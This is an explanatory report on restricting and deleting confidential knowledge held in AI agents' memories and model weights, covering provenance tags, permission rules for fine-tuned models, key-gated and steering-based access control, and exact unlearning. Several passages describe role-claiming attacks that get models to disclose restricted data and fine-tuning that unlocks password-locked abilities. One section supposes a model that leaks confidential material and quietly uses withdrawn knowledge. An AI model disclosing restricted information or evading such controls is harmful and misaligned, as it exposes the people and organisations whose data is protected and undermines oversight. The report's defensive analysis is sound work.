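OpenAI's internal data agent shows how information can move from a document into a shared memory. Xu and colleagues describe personal and global memories. When a user corrects the agent, or the agent finds something useful during a conversation, it offers to save the lesson. Users can also write and edit memories. One screenshot shows the agent offering to save two lessons about ChatGPT's main metrics, followed by a confirmation that they were saved to global memory. In another case, the agent needed to remember an exact string to filter the data for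 a particular experiment.

These memories help the agent avoid repeating mistakes, but they may contain details from restricted sources. Xu and colleagues explain how the agent handles permissions for tables and documents. They don't say whether a global memory inherits the permissions of its source, whether anyone reviews it before other employees can use it, or whether the system removes it when the source is deleted. We therefore can't tell from their account whether memories leak restricted information.

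At the invented lab, Dana might save a note to global memory while still on Harbour: "Runs with the old data mix fail after 40,000 steps." The agent could then use it to help any of the 600 staff. Removing Dana from "harbour-members" or deleting the source log would not affect the note.

Deleting a saved memory may not stop an assistant from using it. Ohrimenko removed a fact from the saved memories of Microsoft's Copilot and asked it to forget the fact, but Copilot used the fact again because it was still in the chat history. Instructions to forget also worked poorly in her larger tests. One model that kept its conversation history still answered 98.5 percent of questions about facts it had been told to remove.

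A lab also cannot rely on old text dropping out of an agent's prompt as a conversation continues. In one of Ohrimenko's examples, a model could read only the last five messages. A user's first message gave his location, and the model repeated information about it in a later reply. After the first message dropped out of the prompt, the model could still use that reply.

### Provenance tags

A provenance tag records which sources an item came from. A 2025 design called MemCube attaches the source, version and sensitivity of each memory when the system writes it, according to *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026). These tags let a deletion spread to everything derived from a document:

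1. When an agent writes a memory, summary or file, the system records the identifiers of the documents and memories in its prompt.
2. If the agent later uses that item to write another one, the system records the first item as a source of the second.
3. When the lab deletes a document, the system follows these links and withdraws every item that depends on it, directly or indirectly.
4. The system rebuilds useful items from their remaining sources.

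For example, an agent might write a memory from a Harbour log, then use that memory and nine unrelated documents to write a weekly summary. Deleting the log would withdraw both the memory and the summary. The system could then write a new summary from the nine documents.

Ohrimenko built a system that tracks links between messages in this way. In a test with invented personal facts, its accuracy on questions about deleted facts fell from 100 to 2.5 percent, while its answers about other facts remained correct. She compared it with deleting every message that resembled the unwanted fact. To remove the unwanted facts as thoroughly, the similarity method had to delete so many other messages that accuracy on the remaining facts fell to 25.8 percent.

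Someone could use an outdated summary while the system is still rebuilding it, so *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) withdraws all affected items before rebuilding any. Six existing memory systems left between 69.8 and 94.3 percent of affected items available after a source changed or disappeared. *MEMOREPAIR* left none, although its design guarantees this if the source records are complete. Most of the withdrawn items did not return after a deletion. Even among candidates for repair, the system restored only 22.4 percent on one set of tasks and 5.1 percent on the other, where many could not be rebuilt without the deleted source.

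### How many sources to count

A model may read 50 passages and use only two of them in a summary. Tagging just those two as sources would avoid unnecessary deletions, but the system can't be sure which passages influenced the text. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) compares counting everything in the prompt as a source with counting only the three items whose embeddings are closest to the new text.

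Researchers planted 71 secrets in long conversations and had a model summarize the conversations and list facts from them. They then deleted the original messages and tried to recover the secrets using all the stored files and any encryption keys that remained.

| Deletion method | Secrets recovered, wholly or by topic |
|---|---|
| Mark messages as deleted | 70 of 71 |
| Destroy each message's encryption key | 67 of 71 |
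| Also erase items linked by the three-source rule | 13 of 71 |
| Also erase items linked by the whole-prompt rule | 0 of 71 |

Destroying a message's key leaves a summary of the message readable if the summary has its own key. Ameur and colleagues solve this by calculating each summary's key partly from the keys of its sources. Destroying one source key then makes everything derived from that source unreadable, including copies the lab hasn't found.

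The whole-prompt rule also erases many harmless items. If a lab deletes each source at random with probability *p*, a memory with *f* sources survives with probability (1 − *p*)^*f*. When the lab deletes 1 percent of its sources, a memory with four sources has a 96 percent chance of surviving, and one with 100 sources has a 37 percent chance.

Ameur and colleagues found a similar pattern. When the model summarised whole sessions and also read earlier summaries, each memory depended on about 180 messages on average, and deleting 1 percent of the messages erased 73 percent of the memories. When the model wrote memories from just four messages at a time, the same deletion erased 3.8 percent. Having the model rewrite the affected memories can repair much of the damage. With the session summaries, a score for answer quality fell from 27.8 to 13.8 after the deletion and returned to 27.9 after the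 rewrite.

If the lab's index holds 40,000 documents, Harbour's 400 make up 1 percent. The loss would probably be smaller than in the session test, because Harbour's documents would mostly appear together in the same 30 people's prompts. The lab can reduce the loss further by keeping projects in separate sessions and writing memories from short sections of a conversation.

### Permissions for derived items

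When Dana changes team, the lab wants to keep Harbour's summaries and memories for the remaining 29 members, so it needs a way to restrict access to this material as well as a way to delete it. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (Liu, 2026) proposes that a derived item should be available only to people who may see all of its sources. A memory that draws on a Harbour log and a guide open to all staff would be available only to Harbour's members. If it also drew on another restricted project, only people with access to both projects could see it. The system can instead write a separate memory for each audience, or save no memory if any of the sources are unknown.

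Liu tested the approach on 10,000 simulated conversation histories. None of the 200,000 prompts examined contained a forbidden item, whereas retrieval without audience limits put forbidden items in 82 percent of its prompts. Keeping forbidden items out depends on the system correctly identifying the people present and the sources of each memory.

The system rechecks permissions before every model call, so a withdrawal takes effect at the next call and can't remove text from a call already in progress. If Harbour's derived items carry the group name "harbour-members", as its documents do, removing Dana from the group ends her access to both.

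### Where tags fail

A lab has to start recording sources before its agents begin saving memories. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, notes that compressing records into summaries may destroy the information needed to trace a later deletion. If the lab has years of memories with no recorded source, it can discard them all or search them for Harbour material, as it would search the index for mislabelled copies. Searching may miss a reworded finding, while discarding everything also loses useful knowledge.

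Tags also miss what people write from memory. If Dana reads a Harbour log and later types its conclusion into another team's design document, the system has no record connecting the two. Ohrimenko's system has the same gap because it links a model's replies to the messages in its prompt, but doesn't link messages that a user wrote separately. Deleting "I live in Paris" would not automatically delete the user's later remark about running beside the Seine.

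For code and reports written by staff, the lab has to rely partly on the people who used the documents. When Dana moves, her manager can ask her, while she still remembers, where she used Harbour's results and which memories she saved.

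## Restricting who may use a model trained on secrets

A fine-tuned model has no permissions for individual documents, so when someone loses access to any of the documents it was trained on, the simplest response is to leave the weights unchanged and stop that person from using the model.

### The all-documents rule

Bhatt and colleagues, who want retrieval systems to check the permissions of everyone in a conversation, propose an equally strict rule for training. Suppose a lab fine-tunes a public model on a set of sensitive documents. A person may use the result only if that person may read every document in the set. If the documents have access lists A₁, A₂ and so on up to Aₙ, the permitted users are the people who appear on all of them:

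permitted users = A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ

Adding a document to the training set can shrink this group or leave it unchanged, but never enlarge it.

The rule covers every document because nobody can reliably tell which ones influenced a particular answer. Data loss prevention tools scan text for sensitive patterns such as account numbers, but they can't determine whether an answer came from a file that the user may not read. A search for copied sentences would also miss a policy or result that the model paraphrased.

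Changing the training process doesn't solve the problem either, according to Bhatt and colleagues. A lab can delete names and repeated passages from the documents before training, but the research findings remain in the text. Differential privacy adds randomness to training so that the result would be almost the same with or without any single record. A number called ε limits the difference, and smaller values give more protection. But a finding from Harbour might appear in hundreds of logs and notes, and in the standard form of the guarantee, a limit of ε for one record becomes 400ε for 400 records. To protect the whole project, the lab would have to add so much randomness that the model learned little of use.

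Under the all-documents rule, the lab doesn't have to estimate how much the model has memorized, because everyone who can query it is already allowed to read all the documents used to fine-tune it.

### Choosing people and documents

Under the rule, a lab must still decide which documents to train on and who may use the model. Bhatt and colleagues represent the permissions as a graph with a line between each person and every document that person may read. A biclique is a group of people and a group of documents in which each person is connected to each document. The lab may train a model on the documents in any biclique and let the people in that biclique use it.

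| | Document 1 | Document 2 | Document 3 | Document 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bob | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chen | Yes | Yes | No | No |

In this small case, the lab could train on documents 1 and 2 and let all three people use the model. It could add document 3 and exclude Chen, or train on all four documents and let only Alice use the model. As the lab adds documents, fewer people may use the model. At the invented lab, a model for all 600 staff could be trained only on documents that all 600 may read, which rules out Harbour.

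If an administrator names the audience in advance, the system only has to scan the documents and keep those that the whole audience may read. Otherwise, Bhatt and colleagues look for a biclique with as many lines as possible, which is the number of people multiplied by the number of documents. Finding the largest one is an NP-complete problem and can take too long in a big organisation, so they use a shortcut:

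1. Take each distinct ACL in turn as a starting group of people.
2. Collect every document that the whole group may read.
3. Add anyone else who may read all of those documents.
4. Discard results with too few people or documents, then choose the one with the highest product.

In the example, the model for three people and two documents scores 6, as does the model for two people and three documents. Alice's private model scores 4. The count is a poor measure of usefulness. If document 3 contains the result that everyone needs, the lab should prefer the model that includes it, even though the first two models tie. Bhatt and colleagues suggest giving important people and documents more weight as an extension.

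### When a permission changes

Suppose the lab chooses documents 1 to 3 and opens the model to Alice and Bob. Its permissions then change.

| Change | With retrieval | With the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Bob loses document 3 | Bob can still search documents 1 and 2 | Bob loses the whole model |
| The lab restricts document 2 to Alice | Bob keeps documents 1 and 3, and Chen keeps document 1 | Only Alice may keep using the model |
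| Chen gains document 3 | Chen can search documents 1 to 3 | Chen may start using the model |

In the first case, Bob still has permission to read two of the three documents, but he can't use what the model learned from them. The lab could train another model on documents 1 and 2 for him and Chen, but it would need a second training run and would have to maintain both models.

Dana also loses access to the model when she changes team, because under the rule only Harbour's 30 members may use a model fine-tuned on its 400 documents. The lab let her keep access to 40 evaluation documents in the index, but that permission doesn't extend to the model, which also learned from the other 360.

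Users are especially likely to lose access to a model trained on many documents. Suppose Alice has a 0.1 percent chance of losing access to each document in a given year, independently of the others. Her chance of keeping access to the model all year is then 67 percent if it was trained on 400 documents, and 2 percent if it was trained on 4,000. Real permissions often change for a whole project at once, so she would probably keep access longer, but her chance of keeping it still falls as the training set grows.

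Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that ACLs can change or contain mistakes, and they leave both problems to future work. Their method therefore identifies who may use the model only as of the day the lab trains it. To keep that group correct, the lab has to recompute it whenever someone changes the ACL on a training document, which requires data lineage.

Shared groups can handle some permission changes. If the lab also uses "harbour-members" to control access to the model, removing Dana from the group removes her access to the model too. But a Harbour manager might restrict one design note to five people by editing the note's own ACL. Under the rule, the other members should then lose access to the model, but they can still use it because the group hasn't changed.

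The rule also applies to people who will read the answers. If Alice wants to draft a message to Chen, who may not read document 3, Bhatt and colleagues propose that the system use a fine-tuned model that both of them may use, or else a general public model.

### Copilot Tuning

Microsoft put a version of this method into Copilot Tuning, which lets large organisations fine-tune models on their own SharePoint files and build agents with those models. According to Microsoft's early guidance for customers, before training the product leaves out files that the security groups chosen for the model can't read, and suggests other groups that would let the customer include more material.

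After training, the customer has to keep the permissions correct. Microsoft's administrator guide explains that the system takes a snapshot of the selected files and their ACLs. Later changes to the source files don't reach the snapshot, and the customer has to retrain the agent to include them. Retention policies on the originals don't apply to the snapshot either, so a policy that deletes a file after a year would leave the training copy in place. Microsoft's FAQ advises customers to treat each model as a copy of its training data.

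The agent has its own sharing settings, which its owner can change at any time. If Bob loses access to document 3 in SharePoint, he can keep using the agent until someone changes those settings or removes him from the group that lets him use it. The guide doesn't describe any check that stops an owner from sharing the agent with someone who can't read all the training files.

Administrators can block an agent immediately. Deleting the agent also deletes the fine-tuned model and the snapshot, which is the most direct evidence of what the model learned. Even if nobody deletes the agent, Microsoft keeps tuning data for at most two years. A lab that expects questions later should therefore keep its own list of the files.

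Switching off tuning for the whole organisation is a less certain way to stop people using existing models. According to one passage in the guide, this prevents the use of tuned agents, but according to a table and a later passage, existing agents remain usable. An administrator who needs to withdraw a model should block that particular agent, then check that it no longer responds.

Microsoft began moving the product to a new system in August 2026, according to a customer notice in itelio's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. It paused tuning through the existing templates and said it would discard any model run that had not finished by 20 August. Agents that already had fine-tuned models would keep using them, and nothing would migrate automatically. Microsoft planned to offer the replacement in Copilot Studio as a public preview from September and make it generally available from December.

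During the pause, customers cannot use the usual method to retrain a model without a file. A customer who needs to remove the file's influence can restrict or delete the agent. Everyone else's old agents continue to run with their existing sharing settings.

### A secret key in the prompt

The all-documents rule can leave a lab with many models, each for a small group. Several research teams have tried to keep one model for everyone and make its answers depend on the user's role.

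Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *SudoLM*, train a model to discuss restricted material only when its system prompt, the instructions placed before the user's question, contains a secret key. The key is a string of ten random tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. They use direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers and makes one more likely relative to the other. For a restricted question *x* with key *k*, the preferred answer *a* is a full reply and the rejected answer *r* is a refusal. The training program minimises

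−log σ(β[log(*f*(*a* | *k*, *x*) / *f*₀(*a* | *k*, *x*)) − log(*f*(*r* | *k*, *x*) / *f*₀(*r* | *k*, *x*))])

Here *f* is the probability that the model now gives to an answer, *f*₀ is the probability before this training, σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the comparison counts. With the key, the loss falls as the full reply becomes more likely and the refusal less likely, and without the key the reverse is true.

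One of the tests resembles the case of a lab whose model has secrets in its weights. Liu and colleagues first fine-tuned models on 4,000 questions and answers about 200 fictional authors, whose details couldn't have appeared in the models' earlier training data. They then restricted the 400 questions about 20 of these authors. With the key, a restricted model based on Llama 3 matched the reference answers almost as well as an unrestricted model, scoring 0.976 against 0.983 on a measure of shared wording.

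Three models decided correctly whether to answer between 94.75 and 98.13 percent of the time, but two of them answered forbidden questions more often than those figures suggest. The scores for two simple baselines are consistent with a test of 4,000 questions that the model should answer and 400 that it should refuse. If the test had that split, the Llama 3 version answered about 43 of the 400 forbidden questions, or 11 percent, and the two Llama 2 versions answered about 17 percent and 1 percent.

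A similar calculation for a second test, which restricted all medical questions, gives less than 1 percent. Medical questions are easy to tell apart from questions on other subjects, while the 20 restricted authors were much like the other 180. Questions about Harbour would probably resemble questions about the lab's other projects, so the test with the authors is closer to the lab's situation.

Liu and colleagues also tried ten wrong keys at each of three lengths and report that the models refused every restricted question. That result is hard to reconcile with the models' disclosures when they were given no key. The wrong keys were random guesses, so the test doesn't cover a key that a staff member has shared or written down.

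The key is also awkward to withdraw. If all 30 Harbour members know it, Dana still knows it after she leaves, and the lab has to train the model to accept a new one. The lab could instead keep the key on a server that uses an ordinary permission check to add it only to the prompts of people in "harbour-members". Removing Dana from the group would then cut her off immediately, provided she had never seen the key.

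### Asking a model to apply the permissions

A lab could describe each user's permissions in the prompt instead of using a key, and rely on the model to follow them. Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Role-Conditioned Refusals* with questions about databases. They defined four roles for each database, with access ranging from everything to only a few harmless tables and columns. A model had to write a database query if the role allowed it and refuse otherwise.

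They compared three designs. In the first, one model made the decision and wrote the query. In the second, one model wrote the query and another checked it against the policy. In the third, they trained an adapter on examples of permitted and forbidden requests.

A Mistral model with an adapter wrongly permitted 7 percent of forbidden requests on databases from Spider, the collection it was trained on, and 19 percent on the larger databases of BIRD, which it had not trained on. The two-step design with GPT-4o-mini did better on BIRD, permitting 5 percent, but worse on Spider, permitting 14 percent. All three designs became less reliable as the policies got longer. The adapter's combined score for correct and complete refusals on BIRD fell from 0.77 with short policies to 0.55 with long ones.

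The roles stayed fixed, so the experiment doesn't show how well a model handles a change such as Dana's. It also tested decisions about a database, which a lab could protect better by putting an ordinary program in front of it. Klisura and colleagues used this kind of program to work out the correct decisions by checking tables and columns against each role. A lab can't do this for facts in weights, which have no tables or columns to check.

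### Steering the model's internal state

Other methods act on a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a prompt. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* that the same question produces different patterns of activations under different permissions. They average the patterns for each permission to get a reference point, called an anchor.

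The system leaves the model's weights unchanged. When a user asks a question, it measures how far the activations are from that user's anchor. If they are close, the model answers normally, and if they are very far, the system refuses. In between, it shifts the activations 60 percent of the way towards the user's anchor and slightly away from the anchors of forbidden permissions.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on 11,000 invented business questions for five departments, including finance, legal and research. The violation rate was 0.5 to 0.9 percent across three models, compared with 1.8 to 3.3 percent when the prompt only stated the rules. The measure counts terms that belong to a forbidden department, so it could miss a disclosure that uses different words. Even with no permission rules, the rate was only 2.5 to 4.7 percent, which suggests that the ordinary questions weren't a hard test.

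Attacks in which users claimed a different role were harder to stop. They succeeded 8 to 10 percent of the time, compared with about 28 to 31 percent when the rules were in the prompt. If each attempt independently had an 8.4 percent chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 58 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, but an agent can make many more than ten.

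In *PERMIT*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train the intervention itself. They found that differences between permissions affect a small number of directions in a model's activations. Their system extracts the part of the activation along those directions, adjusts it with a few numbers learned for each permission, and adds the change back. One version can shift and recombine the values, while a gated version can only reduce them. Both add less than 0.002 percent to the model's trainable weights.

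The test used documents from a simulated hospital system, with four roles and four levels of access for each. The table gives the share of answers that disclosed restricted information.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No permission rules | 96.8% | 97.0% |
| Rules in the prompt | 9.0% | 42.2% |
| Permit, shifting version | 0.0% | 2.5% |
| Permit, gated version | 0.1% | 11.0% |

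When users tried to override the rules, for example by claiming to be administrators, the shifting version disclosed information in 1.0 percent of cases on the Llama model, while rules in the prompt failed in 14.0 percent.

These results are good, but the restricted text was in the prompt, where a retrieval system with correct permissions would not have put it. The test shows that steering can stop a model from repeating text in its prompt, but not that it can stop a model from recalling a fact it learned in training. Zhang and colleagues' test has a similar gap, because they used existing public models and fictional company material. Of these four methods, only SudoLM was tested with secrets that the researchers had deliberately trained into the weights.

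Steering makes a change of role easy to handle. The system chooses the intervention for each request, so it can apply the one for Dana's new team to her next question. As with an index, the application must supply her current role. Five departments or 16 combinations of role and level are much coarser than separate permissions on 400 documents, and Sun and colleagues present their method as an addition to existing access control rather than a replacement.

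### What remains behind the restriction

All four methods keep restricted knowledge available to people allowed to have it. If Alice can get a Harbour result from the model and Bob can't, the weights they share must still contain enough information to produce it. *No More, No Less* (Rauba, Seputis and colleagues, 2026) points out that safety training, output filters and steering also leave the underlying capability in the weights.

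One proposal is to limit the computation a model can use for each request. The method splits each large table of weights into a series of components and uses only the first few for a user with low privileges. Using more components restores the model's abilities. Limiting the components can suppress a type of skill, but it gives a lab no direct way to switch off what the model learned from 400 particular documents. The full weights also stay on the server, so anyone who can run the model with all its components gets back everything that was suppressed.

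These restrictions are most useful against accidental disclosure. For example, a researcher on another team who asks an innocent question might get a refusal instead of a Harbour result. The restrictions protect less against someone who keeps trying, and much less against someone who can train the model, which many ordinary researchers at an AI lab may be able to do.

In *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026) explain that a key in the prompt is weak protection because someone with the weights can train the model to show the locked behavior without the key. They cite 2024 experiments by Greenblatt and colleagues in which a small number of examples was enough to recover abilities that a password was supposed to lock.

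El Feghali and colleagues instead use a key for rearranging the model's weights. The key is a list of pairs of components in different layers, covering about 5 percent of the weights. An authorised user swaps each pair before running the model. The researchers train the model from the start to work in both arrangements, then teach the private facts only to the rearranged version.

A model with 180 million weights learned 400 facts from invented biographies this way. It recalled all 400 with the key and none without it. The researchers also trained the ordinary arrangement on half of the biographies, but after 100 passes through the data it still recalled no facts from the other half. A random part of the key was almost useless unless it covered more than 90 percent of the whole.

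This is stronger evidence than a model refusing wrong passwords, although the models were tiny by current standards and the researchers offer no proof of security. They also list attacks they didn't try, such as a systematic search for the right swaps. A lab can't add the method to a model it has already trained, since rearranging ordinary weights ruins the model. The lab also can't withdraw Dana's access if she has copies of both the key and the weights. To be able to withdraw access, it would have to keep the weights on its own servers, where it could also use ordinary permissions.

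### When the model itself loses clearance

In the cases so far, some people could still use the model's knowledge of Harbour. The lab may instead decide that the model should no longer have that knowledge, perhaps because the model has sent confidential material to the wrong place. If the model gets this knowledge through retrieval, the lab can block the model's own account from Harbour's documents and delete any Harbour text left in prompts and memories.

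The lab could restrict use of a fine-tuned model to the 29 remaining Harbour members. Each of them is allowed to read every training document, so this satisfies Bhatt and colleagues' rule. But the restriction only controls who may question the model. Harbour's results remain in the weights, and the model can still draw on them when it writes code, sends a message through a tool or works on a scheduled task with no person present.

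Restricting use by role doesn't solve this either. The lab could train the model to refuse every question about Harbour, but it would then rely on the behavior of a model it no longer trusts. A model can also use a finding without stating it, for example by avoiding an experiment that Harbour showed would fail. None of the tests of the four methods measured that kind of use.

If the lab leaves the weights unchanged, its remaining option is to stop using the model:

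1. Block all users, agents and scheduled tasks from the model, and end any sessions already running.
2. Replace it with a version from before the Harbour training, or with a general model.
3. Delete the weights, including saved training checkpoints and backups, or lock them away.
4. Find any models that the lab trained from this one or on its answers, and decide whether to withdraw them too.

If the lab trained the model on 40,000 documents, withdrawing it because of the 400 Harbour documents also removes what staff could get from the other 39,600. Separate adapters for each project would reduce that loss. The lab may want to keep one locked copy to investigate what went wrong. That copy still contains what the model learned from Harbour, so the lab has to restrict who can run it and keep it disconnected from other systems.

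## Retraining and separable parts

Instead of withdrawing the whole model, the lab can train a replacement without Harbour's 400 documents. The cost depends largely on how it organised the original training.

### What makes unlearning exact

Exact unlearning has to produce a model that the lab could have obtained by never training on the forget set. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, define this by comparing two procedures. In one, the lab trains on all its documents and then removes the forget set. In the other, it leaves the forget set out from the beginning. The removal is exact if both procedures produce the same distribution of models:

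distribution of *U*(*A*(*D*), *F*) = distribution of *A*(*D* without *F*)

Here *A* is the training procedure, *D* is the full set of documents, *F* is the forget set and *U* is the removal procedure. The definition compares distributions because training involves chance, for example in the order of the documents, so two runs on the same documents usually end with different weights. Runs on different documents could also end with the same weights, so nobody can prove a removal by inspecting the weights, and the evidence has to come from records of how the lab made the model.

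Retraining meets the definition if the lab starts from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, made before the model was trained on the secret. Suppose the lab has a checkpoint from before the first Harbour document was used. If it resumes training from there on everything except Harbour, no step of the new model's training has used Harbour. Retraining is the reference standard because any other method has to be shown to reach the same result.

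The lab can't subtract Harbour's effect from the finished weights, because each training step starts from the weights that the previous steps left. One batch of Harbour documents therefore affects every later step. Differential privacy limits each document's influence but doesn't solve this, because exact unlearning requires that influence to be zero. A model trained with a limit of zero could learn nothing from any document.

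### The cost of retraining

A common estimate of the number of arithmetic operations in a training run is 6 × parameters × tokens, where the parameters are the model's weights. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to calculate the model's prediction and about four to calculate how the weights should change.

Suppose the lab's model has 70 billion parameters. Its 40,000 documents average 5,000 tokens each, and the lab trains on them five times over, which makes 1 billion tokens:

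6 × 70 billion × 1 billion = 4.2 × 10²⁰ operations

A GPU, the type of chip labs use for training, might sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At that rate, the run takes about 290 GPU-hours, or under five hours on 64 GPUs. If Harbour instead entered the model at the start of a stage with 1 trillion tokens, the lab would need about 290,000 GPU-hours, or 24 days on 512 GPUs.

One training run suggests that the rule is roughly right. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens, using 512 GPUs for three days. That is about 36,900 GPU-hours, while the same calculation gives 29,200.

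The length of a retraining run depends on how much data the lab keeps. Harbour makes up only 1 percent of the lab's documents, so leaving it out barely shortens the run.

The lab also has to repeat every later stage of training. After the model learned from internal documents, the lab may have trained it to follow instructions, and then trained it on research tasks by rewarding successful attempts. Both stages started from weights that Harbour had influenced. Training on research tasks may take more computation than the document training, because the model has to generate attempts before it can learn from them.

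The lab also has to replace anything it built from the original model, such as a coding model fine-tuned from it, a smaller model trained on its answers, or adapters fitted to its weights. The lab needs its data lineage to find them all. It also has to test each replacement before staff can use it, so a five-hour fine-tuning run could lead to weeks of work.

### Shards and slices

Bourtoule and colleagues designed a method called SISA to limit how much a lab has to retrain. The name stands for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training:

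1. The lab divides its documents into groups called shards, and puts each document in only one.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard and passes no information between the models.
3. It divides each shard into slices. A model trains on slice 1, then on slices 1 and 2, and continues until it has trained on the whole shard. The lab saves a checkpoint before adding each slice.
4. To answer a question, the system runs all the models and combines their outputs, for example by taking a majority vote.
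5. To remove a document, the lab returns to the checkpoint saved before the model trained on that document's slice. It then repeats the training from there without the document.

*ERASER* (2023) classifies SISA as exact unlearning. The rule for combining outputs must not be trained on the documents, or the lab would have to retrain it too.

Slices save a limited amount of work because the later steps cover more data. With ten slices and the same number of passes at each step, the steps take 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 units of work, or 55 in total. A lab that removes a document from slice 6 must repeat steps 6 to 10, which take 40 units. If the document is in the last slice, the lab repeats only step 10, which takes 10 units. Bourtoule and colleagues calculate that slicing makes retraining at most 1.5 times faster on average when the document is equally likely to be in any slice. The lab can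 save more work if the last slice holds the material it is most likely to withdraw.

The checkpoints also take up space. At two bytes per weight, a model with 70 billion parameters fills 140 gigabytes. Twenty shards with 50 slices each would need 1,000 checkpoints, or 140 terabytes.

Sharding helps most when the deletions fall in few shards. Suppose the lab places documents at random in *S* equally large shards and later deletes *k* of them. One deletion misses a particular shard with probability 1 − 1/*S*, and all *k* deletions miss it with probability (1 − 1/*S*)^*k*. The expected number of shards to retrain is therefore:

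*S*(1 − (1 − 1/*S*)^*k*)

| Documents deleted | Expected number of 20 shards to retrain |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 4.5 |
| 30 | 15.7 |
| 60 | 19.1 |
| 400 | 20 |

Deleting Harbour's 400 documents would require the lab to retrain all 20 models if it had scattered them at random, but only one if it had kept the whole project in one shard, however many Harbour documents it deleted. Bourtoule and colleagues tested a similar idea by grouping data according to how likely people were to withdraw it. This reduced the expected retraining, but accuracy on an image task was 94.4 percent, compared with 95.7 percent for random shards.

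The main tests used 20 shards and 50 slices. On two simple tasks, retraining was 4.63 and 2.45 times faster than starting again, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a harder collection of images in 1,000 categories, retraining was only 1.36 times faster, and accuracy fell by 19.45 percentage points because each model had seen too few examples of each category. An ImageNet answer counted as correct if the right category was among the model's top five.

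The loss was much smaller when all the models started from one already trained on public data. With ten shards on another image task, the same accuracy measure fell by less than one point. Starting from a trained model is closer to the lab's situation, because the lab's documents add to a general model that has already learned a lot.

SISA still doesn't suit a large language model well. Running 20 full models for every question takes about 20 times as much compute as running one. Voting also works badly when the lab keeps each project in its own shard, because only one of the 20 models would be trained on Harbour's data and the other 19 could outvote it. A system with one part per project needs a way to choose the right part for each question.

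### One adapter per project

Adapters make the separate parts much smaller. In the common form, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the lab freezes each large table of weights *W* and trains two small tables, *A* and *B*. The model then uses *W* + *BA*. Since *W* never changes, removing *BA* restores the original model exactly, and that model contains nothing from Harbour if the lab never trained it on Harbour.

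*AdapterSwap* (Fleshman and Van Durme) trains one LoRA adapter for each group of documents that share the same permissions. When someone asks a question, a selector compares it with the subjects of the groups and picks the most relevant adapter that the person may use. If the lab deletes a document, it retrains only the adapter for that document's group. Retraining one adapter took up to 80 times less computation than fine-tuning on everything again.

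They tested the method on about a million web pages from 21 sites, with an adapter for each site. They gave a model the first half of a page and measured its perplexity on the second half. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so a perplexity of 1 means it predicted every token with certainty. They then removed pages, retrained the adapters and repeated the test on the removed pages.

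| Base model | Perplexity before removal | Perplexity after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 2.9 | 13.4 |
| Gemma 7B | 1.7 | 25.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.8 | 11.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.4 | 15.4 |

The main loss of quality comes from the selector, which picked the right adapter 69 to 81 percent of the time. With Mistral, average perplexity was 1.4 when the researchers supplied the right adapter and 1.9 when the selector chose. Combining the top two adapters was much worse, raising Mistral's perplexity to 34.8 and Gemma's to 588. A question that draws on two projects could therefore be a problem, but the researchers didn't test that case, since each page belonged to a single site.

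The adapters meet the definition of exact unlearning, but Fleshman and Van Durme fit the selector to sample documents from every group. To delete Harbour completely, the lab should also refit the selector without Harbour's samples.

*Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) defines a security domain as a set of records that require the same credentials. It proposes three ways to serve a user who may read several domains. Activate switches on the separate adapter for each of those domains, Merge combines those adapters into one, and Union trains a new adapter on all the documents in the user's domains. The paper tests the separation between domains by measuring whether a model does better on domains the user may read than on those the user may not.

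These choices affect how much work removal takes. With Activate, the lab deletes Harbour's adapter. With Merge, it must also rebuild every merged adapter that included Harbour. With Union, it must retrain every adapter whose documents included Harbour. Ten projects can form 1,023 combinations, and 512 include Harbour. A real lab would train only the combinations its staff need, but even a few dozen could make each removal a substantial job. All three approaches give exact removal if the lab replaces everything that used Harbour.

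*AC-LoRA* (Lazier and colleagues, 2025) also keeps one adapter for each permissioned dataset. It chooses adapters that the user may access and that are similar to the question, then uses the similarity scores to combine their answers. Lazier and colleagues report that it matches or exceeds other ways of mixing adapters. It needs no trained selector, but it stores embeddings of the documents with each adapter, so the lab has to delete those embeddings along with the adapter. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) keeps an adapter for each level of access and trains a small router to recognise a key for each one. Changing a key only locks its adapter, so the lab has to delete the adapter to remove the knowledge stored in it.

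### What a model loses by learning separately

A model trained on only one project can't learn from what the others have in common, such as the lab's vocabulary or the usual structure of its reports. *DOMBA* (Segal, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025) measured this effect with recipes and film reviews, treating each type of dish or each film as an access level. A single model trained on all the recipes had a perplexity of 15.6 on new recipes of the same types, while separate models for each type averaged 27.9.

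The alternative, DOMBA, uses two models, each trained on about half of the access levels. Suppose the model trained on Harbour gives "overflow" a very high probability as the next word in a sentence about why a method failed, while the other model, which wasn't trained on Harbour, gives it a low one. DOMBA combines the two models' probabilities so that a word can be likely only if it is likely under both.

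DOMBA first divides each word's probability in each model by a typical probability for that model. If "overflow" scores 5,000 in the model trained on Harbour data and 20 in the other, an ordinary average would be 2,510. DOMBA can use the smaller score, 20, and then rescale the scores of all the words into probabilities. Common phrases and general writing style remain likely because both models have learned them.

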